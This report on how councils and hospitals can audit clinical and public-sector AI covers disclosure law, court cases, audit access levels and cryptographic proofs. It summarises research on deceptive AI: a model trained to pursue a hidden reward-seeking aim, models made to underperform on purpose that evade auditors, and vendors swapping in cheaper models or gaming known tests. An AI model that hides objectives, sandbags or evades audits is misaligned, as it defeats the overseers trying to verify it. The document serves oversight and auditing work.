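These are mostly objections to publishing code, and they apply much less to showing it to one examiner under a confidentiality agreement. They hardly apply to test results, because a competitor learns little from the number of cancers a mammography tool missed. A vendor could still object that hundreds of hospitals might each send an examiner, which would take up its engineers' time and make a leak more likely. That objection is fair, and it is a reason to use a shared examiner or a regulator instead of having every city inspect the code separately.

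### Trade agreements

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA in the United States, CUSMA in Canada) also limits demands for code. Article 19.16 of Global Affairs Canada's published text, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, forbids each country to require access to source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. It also protects any algorithm expressed in that code, defining an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result".

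The article protects only software owned by a person from one of the other two countries. It would not help a US vendor against a US city, but it could help the same vendor against a Canadian province that made disclosure a condition of selling hospital software there. Even a Canadian or Mexican vendor could not use the agreement to overturn a US city's ordinance in court, because the US law implementing the agreement lets only the federal government bring such lawsuits.

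As an exception, regulators and courts can require a company to provide source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that this is too narrow, because officials may need to see the code before they have grounds for an investigation and so would have to wait for documented harm. The wording is somewhat broader than that criticism suggests, since an "inspection" or "examination" need not follow an injury. But it covers only regulatory bodies and courts, and a hospital board or patient panel is unlikely to qualify as either.

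The digital trade chapter also excludes government procurement, so a public hospital can ask for code as a term of purchase without breaching Article 19.16. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, a trade association, mentions this exclusion in connection with Canada's plans for storing government data. Article 19.16 does not mention model weights. ICPA lists a side letter on source code and weights among the changes that could come out of the current review, but had found no comprehensive US or Mexican proposal for digital trade in published government text.

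### What regulators can see, and what they ask for

National regulators have stronger rights than local bodies, but they seldom begin with the code.

| Regulator | What it can obtain | What it usually works from |
|---|---|---|
| FDA (United States) | Information it needs to decide on an application; records during inspections | Descriptions of the software, hazard analyses and test results |
| MHRA (United Kingdom) | Information it demands by legal notice when it enforces the device rules | The maker's registration for the lowest-risk devices; an outside body's review for others |
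| Notified bodies (European Union) | The maker's technical file; under the AI Act, also the data and, as a last resort, the trained model | The technical file and checks on how the company manages quality |
| Market surveillance authorities (European Union) | Documents and data; source code on two conditions | Documents, complaints and tests |

In its 2023 guidance on software in device applications, the FDA asks for the software's design, an analysis of what could go wrong, test reports and a list of known faults that remain in the product. It does not routinely ask for source code. In draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the FDA asks for more about the model itself, including its inputs, training data and performance in different patient groups.

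The agency can examine code when it has a reason to. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into patients' bodies, some of them caused by software errors. In 2010 it offered to check pump makers' code for programming mistakes before they applied to sell a product. FDA inspectors can also read and copy the records that device makers must keep. For some devices, they can inspect nearly any record that bears on whether the product breaks the law, which probably includes source code.

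None of this gives a city council access. Federal law makes it an offence for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work, with exceptions for the courts and Congress but not for councils. The FDA may have no file to share on the many decision tools it does not review.

### European notified bodies and Article 74

In the European Union, the maker of a medical device above the lowest risk class normally needs approval from a notified body. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that governments authorise to check products, and they charge the manufacturer for the work. They review the manufacturer's technical file and can ask for more tests. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives them a right to the data used for training and testing. If other reasonable ways of checking the system have failed, they can examine the trained model, including its parameters,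 which could give them the weights as well as the code.

Market surveillance authorities are the public bodies that check products already on sale. Article 74(13) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets them see a high-risk system's source code only after a reasoned request. The authority must need the code to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must already have exhausted, or found insufficient, tests and checks based on the maker's data and documents. The European Commission's *Article 74* page adds that authorities can exercise their powers remotely.

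An authority that suspects scan-reading software of missing strokes would therefore start with the maker's test results and data. If those did not settle the question, it could explain why and ask for the code. This order protects vendors from speculative requests for their code, but a company could delay such a request for a long time by supplying incomplete documents slowly. The power also has little use yet for medical devices, because the relevant requirements will not apply to them until August 2028.

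The Act also covers rented models. Under Article 75(3), in the text from Mishcon de Reya, an authority that cannot complete its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can request that information from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The EU amended this part of the Act in 2026 and added further articles on the AI Office's powers. No American hospital or council has an equivalent right to information from the company that built the model.

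Authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, so a local committee cannot read it. But anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to an authority, and a hospital's own test results could give that authority reason to ask for more.

### Babylon's symptom checker

Regulators may never ask for a product's code if it enters the market in a low-risk class. Babylon Health, a British company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested what to do next. Babylon registered it in Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device. The maker of an ordinary Class I device classifies it, declares that it meets the rules and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). No outside body has to examine the device first.

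David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, spent years posting examples of what he considered dangerous advice from Babylon's chatbot. In one, it suggested that a woman's symptoms might be a panic attack but warned a man with the same symptoms of a possible heart attack. Babylon replied in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and reported fewer than 100 concerns, and that its own doctors had confirmed errors in 20 of them. Because Watkins was looking for failures, these figures don't show how often ordinary users got bad advice, but they do show that a doctor without access to the code could find errors in a product already in use.

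In March 2021 the technology news site TechCrunch reported on a letter in which the MHRA told Watkins that it shared his concerns. The regulator also acknowledged a gap in how the law dealt with such chatbots. The record supports the view that British oversight had relied heavily on the maker's own classification, though this was how the rules worked, not a private favour to Babylon.

The MHRA can also demand information from a company by legal notice, and ignoring the notice is an offence. But to use that power well, it needs some reason to investigate. EU rules that took effect in May 2021 put most diagnostic software in a class that requires outside review. Great Britain kept rules derived from the older EU ones, and in 2022 the government said it intended to move more software into higher classes. When a vendor tells a British committee that its product is "MHRA registered", the committee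 should ask for the risk class and the name of any outside body that reviewed it.

### New York's attempt to publish the code

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct the police. The proposal would also have let the public submit data and see the results. Vacca had tried for years to learn how the police department set the number of officers in his local precincts. "I don't know what factors go into it," he told colleagues, according to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*.

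Police officials said the bill would take away a tactical advantage, and technology companies objected to publishing proprietary code. In December the Council passed a version that set up a task force instead. Vacca called the change a normal part of lawmaking. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, was disappointed and pointed out that the task force had no power to investigate.

Without that power, the task force that replaced the Council's demand for code could not obtain even a proper list of the systems it was supposed to study. In April 2019 two of its members complained to the Council that the city had not given them information about those systems. The final report that November recommended a central structure for managing the city's algorithms.

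The original bill might also have disappointed its supporters, because it would have applied to city agencies, some of which did not hold their vendors' code. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University who helped prepare expert testimony for the Council, told Government Technology that the city did not need to disclose the source code. She suggested better contracts and independent bias audits, so that people could learn what a program considers and how it reaches its decisions.

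### Forty-two requests for records

Goodman had already tested what public agencies would release. She and Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six programs that governments used to make predictions in areas such as policing, bail and child welfare. They asked for basic facts about how the programs worked and published the results in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018).

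Almost none of the agencies could supply enough information to explain their programs. The exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which provided the factors in its child welfare model, the weight of each factor, and substantial detail about how researchers had developed the model. Some courts that used a bail risk score replied that their agreement with the foundation behind it prevented them from releasing the information.

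Many agencies had never written down what they wanted their programs to achieve or how they had checked them, and had not insisted that vendors explain how the programs worked. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that this was a bigger problem than companies' claims of trade secrecy. Goodman also told Government Technology that most cities withhold information because they fear repercussions from the software companies.

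The programs in the study were not hospital products, so its results cannot show how often hospitals would refuse.

### Idaho's secret care budgets

People who lose care because of a formula may have a stronger claim to see it than a council does. Idaho runs a programme for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people on low incomes. The programme pays for help at home, and software sets each person's annual spending limit.

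The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor visits and fills in a form of about six pages on topics such as eating, mobility and nursing needs. The software starts with a fixed sum and adjusts it for each answer. For one woman it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other answers.

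In 2011 many people in Idaho learned that their Medicaid budgets would fall. When they asked why, state officials said the formula was a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials at first also claimed an exemption under Idaho's public-records law, but later backed down. Courthouse News reported that the plaintiffs sued in January 2012, arguing that federal Medicaid law requires the method to be "open to public inspection". Stanley (2017), who interviewed Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, reported in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that a judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks.

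Eppink said his side spent roughly $50,000 on testing the formula. The court's account of what was wrong is damning:

- The state had started with 3,512 past records but built the formula on only 733, because the rest had errors or gaps. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million.
- The data included too few people from the area around Caldwell.
- Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so.
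- They estimated that it gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but had never counted how many.

The state answered that its sample was large enough and that the average person spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that hundreds of people could have too little money even if the average person had enough. Before the state abolished a stage of human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the formula's general error rate, since people with low budgets had more reason to ask for a review, but a reliable system would be unlikely to need so many corrections.

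The state had the formula all along, but its staff could not explain it. When Eppink questioned officials under oath, each said that someone else understood the calculation. In 2016 the court held that the formula was so arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before taking away a benefit. The state had to introduce regular testing and better data.

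A second dispute concerned an outside publisher's user manual for a needs assessment. Idaho was considering the assessment, which 20 other states used, but the publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court to let it follow that policy. In 2023 Judge Candy Dale refused and wrote that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023), a press release from the group that represents the plaintiffs. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the state could instead choose a tool whose publisher does not withhold the information.

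Winning access did not fix the programme quickly. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who oversees compliance. According to ACLU of Idaho's case page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, Idaho had still not introduced a fair new system. A similar ruling is unlikely to give a committee access to most hospital software, because due process applies to government decisions that take something from a person, and a private hospital's sepsis alert is not such a decision.

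### Arkansas and the error in the contractor's software

In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses' judgement had previously played a larger part in the decision. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The formula came from an international network of academic researchers, and a contractor turned it into software for the state.

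In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the litigation had revealed two errors. The contractor had used a version that failed to account for diabetes problems, and a separate mistake in how cerebral palsy was handled produced wrong results for hundreds of people. Anyone who read only the researchers' formula could have missed both errors, because the contractor's version differed from it.

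Arkansas lost in state court because it had failed to give the public proper notice of the change, not because the code was secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and a lower court made the ban permanent the following year. Lawyers for patients can sometimes win on procedural grounds like this without proving that a model is inaccurate.

### What Trelleborg's code contained

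In Trelleborg, a Swedish city of about 40,000 people, software decides some monthly applications for welfare payments without a caseworker. It follows fixed rules, not rules learned from data. In 2018 a union official, Simon Vinge, asked how the software reached its decisions. More than a year later he complained to Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, after which he received some screenshots and a flow chart.

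The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code itself. Trelleborg first said that the code was not an official document and then called it a trade secret, but an administrative court rejected the city's arguments and ordered it to release the code. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that the release contained 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of which appeared to be out of use. The program also depended on other software and on data that the city had not released. With a lot of work, readers could begin to outline how the program made decisions, but Vinge said that having the code changed nothing.

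The files also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people. Trelleborg had passed one newspaper's request to the Danish company that wrote the software, which supplied the files, and nobody had screened the code before its release. The release supports the vendors' warning about privacy, but personal records should never have been in the code, and a basic check would have caught them. The disclosure revealed a fault that neither the city nor its contractor had noticed in about two years.

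### Which refusals a buyer could have avoided

A committee that is refused access to the code should ask which section of the law or clause of the contract the refusal is based on, because the answer determines what to do next.

| Reply | What it rests on | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The regulator cannot share the maker's file" | Law | Send the regulator local evidence and ask it to investigate |
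| "The code is exempt from the records law" | Law, if the exemption really fits | Appeal, and ask separately for the contract and test results |
| "Our licence forbids us to show you" | A contract | Ask the vendor for written consent now, and change the clause at renewal |
| "The publisher does not let patients see the manual" | A contract or company policy | Choose another product, or ask a lawyer whether patients have a right to see it |
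| "The vendor rents the model and has no weights" | The vendor does not have them | Ask for tests of the whole product, and for notice when the rented model changes |
| "We have no record of how anyone tested it" | Nobody wrote the document | Require a local test |

Refusals to disclose have the firmest legal basis when they cover regulators' files or genuine trade secrets in public records. Trelleborg and Idaho both claimed that their formulas were trade secrets and failed, so a committee can challenge such a claim. A committee that still cannot get the code may be able to get an explanation of each decision, which was what the people in Idaho needed first.

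The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that governments prevent refusals based on a contract by considering a bidder's commitment to openness alongside its price, or by making data-sharing a condition of the contract. It acknowledges that these approaches have drawbacks. Even a hospital with little bargaining power can try to remove a clause that stops it from showing test results to its own board.

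No court or regulator can obtain results from a test that nobody ran. Brauneis and Goodman's requests suggest that missing records are a common obstacle, and Idaho never counted how many people its formula had underfunded. A hospital with no such records has to run its own local test.

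## What access to the code shows, and how claims can be checked without disclosure

If the vendor of a sepsis model agrees to let an outside examiner inspect it, what the examiner learns will depend on which parts of the system the vendor gives access to.

### What each level of access can answer

| Access | What an examiner can do | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
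| Outputs only | Submit real or invented patients and record the scores | Does the score fall when one blood test is missing? | Why does it fall? |
| Weights | Trace how a score arises and search systematically for inputs that break the model | Which small change to a scan would hide a tumour from the software? | How did that weakness get there? |
| Source code | Read how the program prepares data, trains and computes | Does the program treat an empty field as the manual describes? | How well does the model predict? |
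| Training data | Count the patients and check the labels | Did the model learn from enough people over 80? | What did it learn from them? |
| Development records | Read the design choices, internal tests and known faults | Did the maker know that the model missed sepsis in cancer patients? | Are the records complete? |

Researchers group these levels in slightly different ways. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts source code, training data and development records as "outside-the-box" access, because they describe how a company made a system. The paper also describes grey-box access, in which an examiner sees a few internal values, such as the probability a language model gave to each word it considered.

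Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the type of model and its training settings. Two of these models could be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular patient. An examiner who has only the data or the training code can therefore spot warning signs but cannot say how the finished product will behave.

Those warning signs can be valuable. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify that choice of weight. Anyone who had read the training objective of the algorithm that Mathur described to New York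 councillors would have seen that it predicted spending rather than illness.

Full black-box access means being able to choose a system's inputs as well as see its outputs. A hospital may not have this even for software it uses every day, although it sees the scores of the patients it treats. To find out whether a missing blood test lowers a sepsis score, an analyst has to submit the same invented patient twice, with and without the result. The hospital needs a test copy of the system to do this, and should ask for one in the contract.

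### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. An image or a page of text can vary in so many ways that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss a fault that only a rare input triggers. Tests can reveal failures, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that none remain.

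The weights make the search much faster. With them, an examiner can calculate for every pixel of a scan whether making it slightly lighter or darker would push the software towards the answer "no tumour". The examiner changes each pixel slightly in the direction that does so, repeats the calculation, and may soon have an image that looks unchanged to a radiologist but that the software misreads.

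Weights also let an examiner study what information a model holds internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With outputs alone, an examiner can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. With the weights, the examiner can also train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the numbers the chatbot computes internally. If the program does no better than chance, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them.

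A hospital's examiner could run the same check to see whether scan-reading software can tell patients' ethnicity from their scans. A negative result would be reassuring, but a positive one would not show that the software used ethnicity in its decisions.

A company that knows the test questions can adjust its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can also learn little from outputs about the cause of a failure, so the company may correct the examples the auditor found and miss the rest.

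Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, often under deliberate attack, so it applies most strongly to scan readers, scribes and patient chatbots. It matters less for the sepsis model, because the hospital mainly needs to know how often the alert is wrong about the patients who actually arrive, and it can measure that from the model's outputs.

### The case for starting with outputs

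Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare this to crash-testing a car, while access to the model's weights would also let an auditor inspect every component. Only tests of the finished model show how the product behaves, and black-box tests reveal the least of the vendor's technology.

This approach also lets an auditor test a system before launch and try situations that have not happened yet. The same test works on any product that takes the same inputs. A group of hospitals could run one set of invented patients through three vendors' sepsis models and compare the scores, even if the models work differently inside.

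Cen and Alur also think software is easier to audit in this way than people, because a manager who knows an auditor is watching may behave better than usual, while a program can process thousands of test cases just as it would process real ones. This holds only if the vendor submits the version it sells, and Cen and Alur list manipulated audits among the problems that still need work. They also acknowledge that auditors cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that outputs may not give an injured patient the explanation needed to seek redress.

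Their most useful idea for a committee is about the burden of proof. They treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system stays within a limit. The amount by which the system exceeds the limit is *g*, so the system complies if *g* ≤ 0. If the rule is that sensitivity may differ by at most 5 percentage points between two ethnic groups, *g* is the size of that difference minus 5.

An auditor can presume that a product complies (*g* ≤ 0) until the evidence shows otherwise, but then the vendor benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes that the product does not comply (*g* > 0), the vendor has to supply enough cases to show that it does. The invented mammography vendor from the sample sheet had tested its tool on only ten Black women with cancer. It would get the benefit of the doubt under the first presumption but would have to run a larger test under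 the second. A hospital board can write the second presumption into its purchasing policy without doing any statistics.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than a system's outputs, and Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access risks leaks. They differ mainly over how much access to give by default. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot suit the details of each one.

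A council whose hospital uses AI for nine different purposes has the problem that concerns Cen and Alur. It would probably learn more from testing the outputs of every system than from examining one in depth, though it might reserve in-depth examination for a tool whose errors could kill. In either case, it should adopt, at no cost, Casper and colleagues' recommendation that every audit report state what access the auditor had and which methods they used.

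### Why source code may be neither necessary nor sufficient

In a 2017 law review article, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an automated system to account. Code is hard to analyse, and a company might publish one version and run another. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, the abstract of a talk on the same argument, warns that overseers have little assurance that the rules they receive match the decisions real users get.

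Some results depend on more than the code. A London School of Economics blog post gives the example of a computerised lottery. An expert can confirm that the program picks a winner at random, but the pick may depend on the exact time or on what the computer was doing at that moment. Nobody can recreate those conditions later, so even the full code would not show whether the right person won.

Public code can also contain serious faults that nobody notices. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* describes Heartbleed, a security flaw introduced in 2011 into a program that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. Skilled programmers worked with the program regularly, but nobody found the flaw for about two and a half years.

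Access to the code may be unnecessary if a company can prove its claims in another way. Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic tools that would let an agency commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it had applied that rule to everyone, without publishing the rule. Such a proof would show that the agency was consistent, but the rule itself could still be unfair.

The argument also has limits because some faults, such as the contractor's errors in Arkansas, are in the program itself. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always" be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues' claim that there are "often" better ways is much easier to defend.

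### What research since 2025 has added

Recent experiments have tested these arguments on language models. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim: doing whatever it predicted the scoring system in its training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits what Casper and colleagues had argued.

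Access to a model's internals does not always help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them, even when it examined the models' internals.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines whether customers can tell if a company has quietly replaced the advertised language model with a cheaper one. Tests that relied only on the text of the answers were weak at catching subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model. A hospital with an excellent audit of one version of an AI scribe may therefore be unable to tell whether it is using that version.

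### DeepMind Health's panel, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind Health gave outsiders unusually generous access. In 2016 its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman appointed nine unpaid reviewers, none of whom he had known before. They included Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became chair; Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel signed a short pledge but no confidentiality agreement, and they could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts and had no say in whom they hired, according to the panel's first annual report (2017). They spent £59,315 in the first year. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow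 DeepMind's example.

The company's main product was Streams, a phone app that warned staff at the Royal Free hospital in London about acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage to the kidneys. The warnings came from a standard NHS formula that looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and involved no machine learning. DeepMind's learned models for reading eye scans and planning radiotherapy were still research projects. The panel can therefore show what outsiders do with generous access to a company, but not what they would learn from the weights of a model already in use on patients.

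The panel admitted that it lacked the expertise to judge the security of DeepMind's technology. It invited three specialist firms to bid and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks examining the app, its connections to other systems, the servers, the data centre and the company's development practices. They found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. A year later the panel considered the problems resolved and saw no need to repeat the audit.

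In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert describes this work as an audit of everything from the code to the physical security of the data centre. He once asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, and it said it had no need to because it knew its software was secure. But First Base's job was to find out whether an intruder could get in, not whether the kidney warnings were correct, and it did not examine the hospital's own systems.

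Some of the panel's most practical findings came from specialists in how people use equipment and did not require access to the code. Hu-Tech, a consultancy, noted that clinicians could not use the app's screen in surgical gloves and recommended a better way to handle large numbers of alerts. Experts also thought that staff could misunderstand a yes-or-no button labelled "will you see this person", and DeepMind replaced it.

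The panel also hired a lawyer to examine the transfer of 1.6 million patients' records from the Royal Free to DeepMind. He concluded that the company had acted only on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law.

Even with this access, the reviewers sometimes seemed unsure of basic facts. At a press briefing that month, Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative later told Quartz that the app used none and that Burbidge may have misspoken, which is plausible because the panel's written report had described Streams correctly. But the panel also told Quartz that it had not discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for its work with the Royal Free had changed. None of the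 nine reviewers was a specialist in data protection, the subject of the main controversy.

A panel that can publish everything may also be told less. Huppert later wrote that DeepMind could not tell the reviewers about some matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they had signed no confidentiality agreement.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and recommended a more robust separation between the two companies. By then DeepMind had tightened some of the panel's terms. The reviewers had agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual report, and DeepMind had the final say on new members. Each reviewer was to receive £6,157 a year.

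On 13 November 2018, five months after that report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. The health team formally joined Google Health in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019). Huppert writes that the panel had improved how DeepMind Health worked, but that neither group that took over its work used an equivalent arrangement.

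Huppert blames an internal reorganisation for the panel's end, and the panel had no legal right to continue. A hospital can protect itself better with a contract term that gives an examiner access even if the vendor changes owner.

### Secrecy agreements, escrow and secure environments

The simplest way to check private code is to hire an expert who promises to keep it secret. Casper and colleagues point to established practice in other fields. More than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict professional rules. An auditor may even be less likely to leak secrets than the company's own staff, since AI developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

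The agreement should protect the code but let the auditor publish findings. It could forbid the auditor to reveal how the model works but allow the publication of error rates, serious faults and the vendor's response. Under such an agreement, DeepMind could have told the members of its panel more, but the public would have had to trust the members not to leave out anything important.

Under an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its code with a neutral company, which releases it under certain conditions, usually if the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the product. A basic deposit typically costs a few thousand dollars a year. Escrow can keep software running after a vendor fails, but it doesn't help a committee judge the software's quality, because normally nobody examines the clinical performance of the deposited software. For a machine-learning system, the contract should require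 the vendor to deposit the weights and input settings as well as the code, make a new deposit with every update, and allow an auditor to examine the deposited material after a serious incident.

Vendors may not be able to deposit everything. In 2005 North Carolina required voting machine makers to put all their source code in escrow. Diebold, then one of the largest makers, said it could not hand over code that belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, and left the state's market. A scribe vendor that rents its language model would have the same problem.

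A secure environment lets an auditor work with the real system without taking a copy away. The vendor might provide a locked room with offline computers, or let the auditor run tests remotely while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then sends the tests to run on the real model and data. Even this arrangement needs rules, because an auditor could use certain internal values to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes about individual requests.

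Some computer chips can keep a model and patient records encrypted in memory, run the model in a protected area, and issue a signed statement of which software they loaded. The hospital can then use the model without seeing its weights, and without showing patient records to the vendor. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 processor, this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

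The hospital then has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker must open the computer, which is difficult for an outsider but possible for the company that runs the data centre.

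### A cryptographic proof, step by step

A vendor can also prove mathematically which model produced an output while keeping the weights secret. For a sepsis alert, it would work like this:

1. The vendor runs the model's weights through a mathematical function that turns them into a short string of characters, the model's fingerprint. If a single weight changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. The vendor publishes the fingerprint.
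2. An auditor tests the model and publishes the results next to the fingerprint. An auditor who has the file can recompute the fingerprint to check that it is the right version. One who has only outputs can ask for a proof with each test result.
3. When the model scores a real patient, the vendor's computer produces a proof along with the score. The proof covers one claim: the vendor knows a set of weights that match the published fingerprint, and those weights turn this patient's inputs into this score.
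4. The hospital's computer checks the proof against the inputs, the score and the fingerprint. If the vendor has used any other weights, the check will almost certainly fail.
5. After an update the fingerprint changes, so the hospital knows that the old audit no longer covers the model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show a hospital that a claim about its model is true without revealing anything else about the weights. The vendor's computer rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations, and the hospital's computer checks them at random points that the vendor could not have predicted. A false calculation would break the equations at nearly all of those points, so a few checks are enough. In most current systems, the vendor still has to disclose the model's general design, such as the number and size of its layers.

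The proof usually requires the vendor to round the model's weights, because proof systems work with whole numbers. Rounding can change some scores slightly, so the auditor should test the rounded version. If a hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data, as Mass General Brigham did, the retrained model will have its own fingerprint, and the hospital cannot rely on an audit of another version.

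### What proofs cost

How long a proof takes depends mainly on the size of the model. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020) took about four minutes to prove how accurate a single decision tree was on 5,000 cases. The tree had 1,029 nodes, the points where a tree branches or ends. Epic's sepsis model combines many trees and would take longer, but it is tiny compared with a language model.

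Researchers can now also produce such proofs for smaller language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof of one run of a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took under 15 minutes to produce on a graphics processor and was smaller than 200 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proved a run of GPT-2, an older model with about 120 million weights, in less than 25 seconds, more than a hundred times faster than earlier systems. Commercial models are often much larger than 13 billion weights, and their developers rarely disclose the size.

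If a hospital's AI scribe writes 1,000 notes a day with a 13-billion-weight model, and each note needs one 15-minute proof, the vendor would use 250 hours of processor time a day. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the proofs would cost $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. A 15-minute proof would also be too slow for an alert that a nurse needs immediately.

Random checks are much cheaper. The vendor delivers all the notes as usual, and the hospital then picks 20 at random and asks for proofs, which costs about $10 a day. The vendor cannot know in advance which notes the hospital will pick. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of them, 20 checks would have about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of missing the substitution. After two days, the chance would be about 1.5%. These prices exclude the engineering work needed to adapt the product, which is probably the largest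 expense for the first hospital that asks.

### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the vendor used the model that the auditor tested, but not that the model is good. A sepsis model that misses half of all cases can produce valid proofs, and so can one that works well in Michigan but badly in a rural hospital with older patients. Only a test of the model's outputs on local patients can show how well it works for them.

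The proof also covers only the calculation between the inputs and the score. If the hospital has linked the wrong laboratory field to the model, the proof will confirm that the model correctly processed the wrong number. Nor does the proof cover the threshold, the pop-up or the nurse's response, which all come after the score.

### Which option suits a small council

The costs in this table are rough estimates for one product.

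| Option | Cost | Whom the council has to trust | Fit for a small council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor bound to secrecy | Probably tens of thousands of dollars | The auditor's skill and independence | Good if several hospitals share the cost |
| Escrow | A few thousand dollars a year | The escrow company, and the vendor to deposit the right version | Useful if the vendor might fail; weak as a check on quality |
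| Locked room or remote testing | The auditor's fee plus the vendor's preparation | The auditor, and the vendor to load the real system | Better left to a shared auditor or regulator |
| Protected area on a chip | Low running costs where the vendor's data centre already offers it | The chip maker and the data centre | Reasonable as a contract term, with an expert to check the setup |
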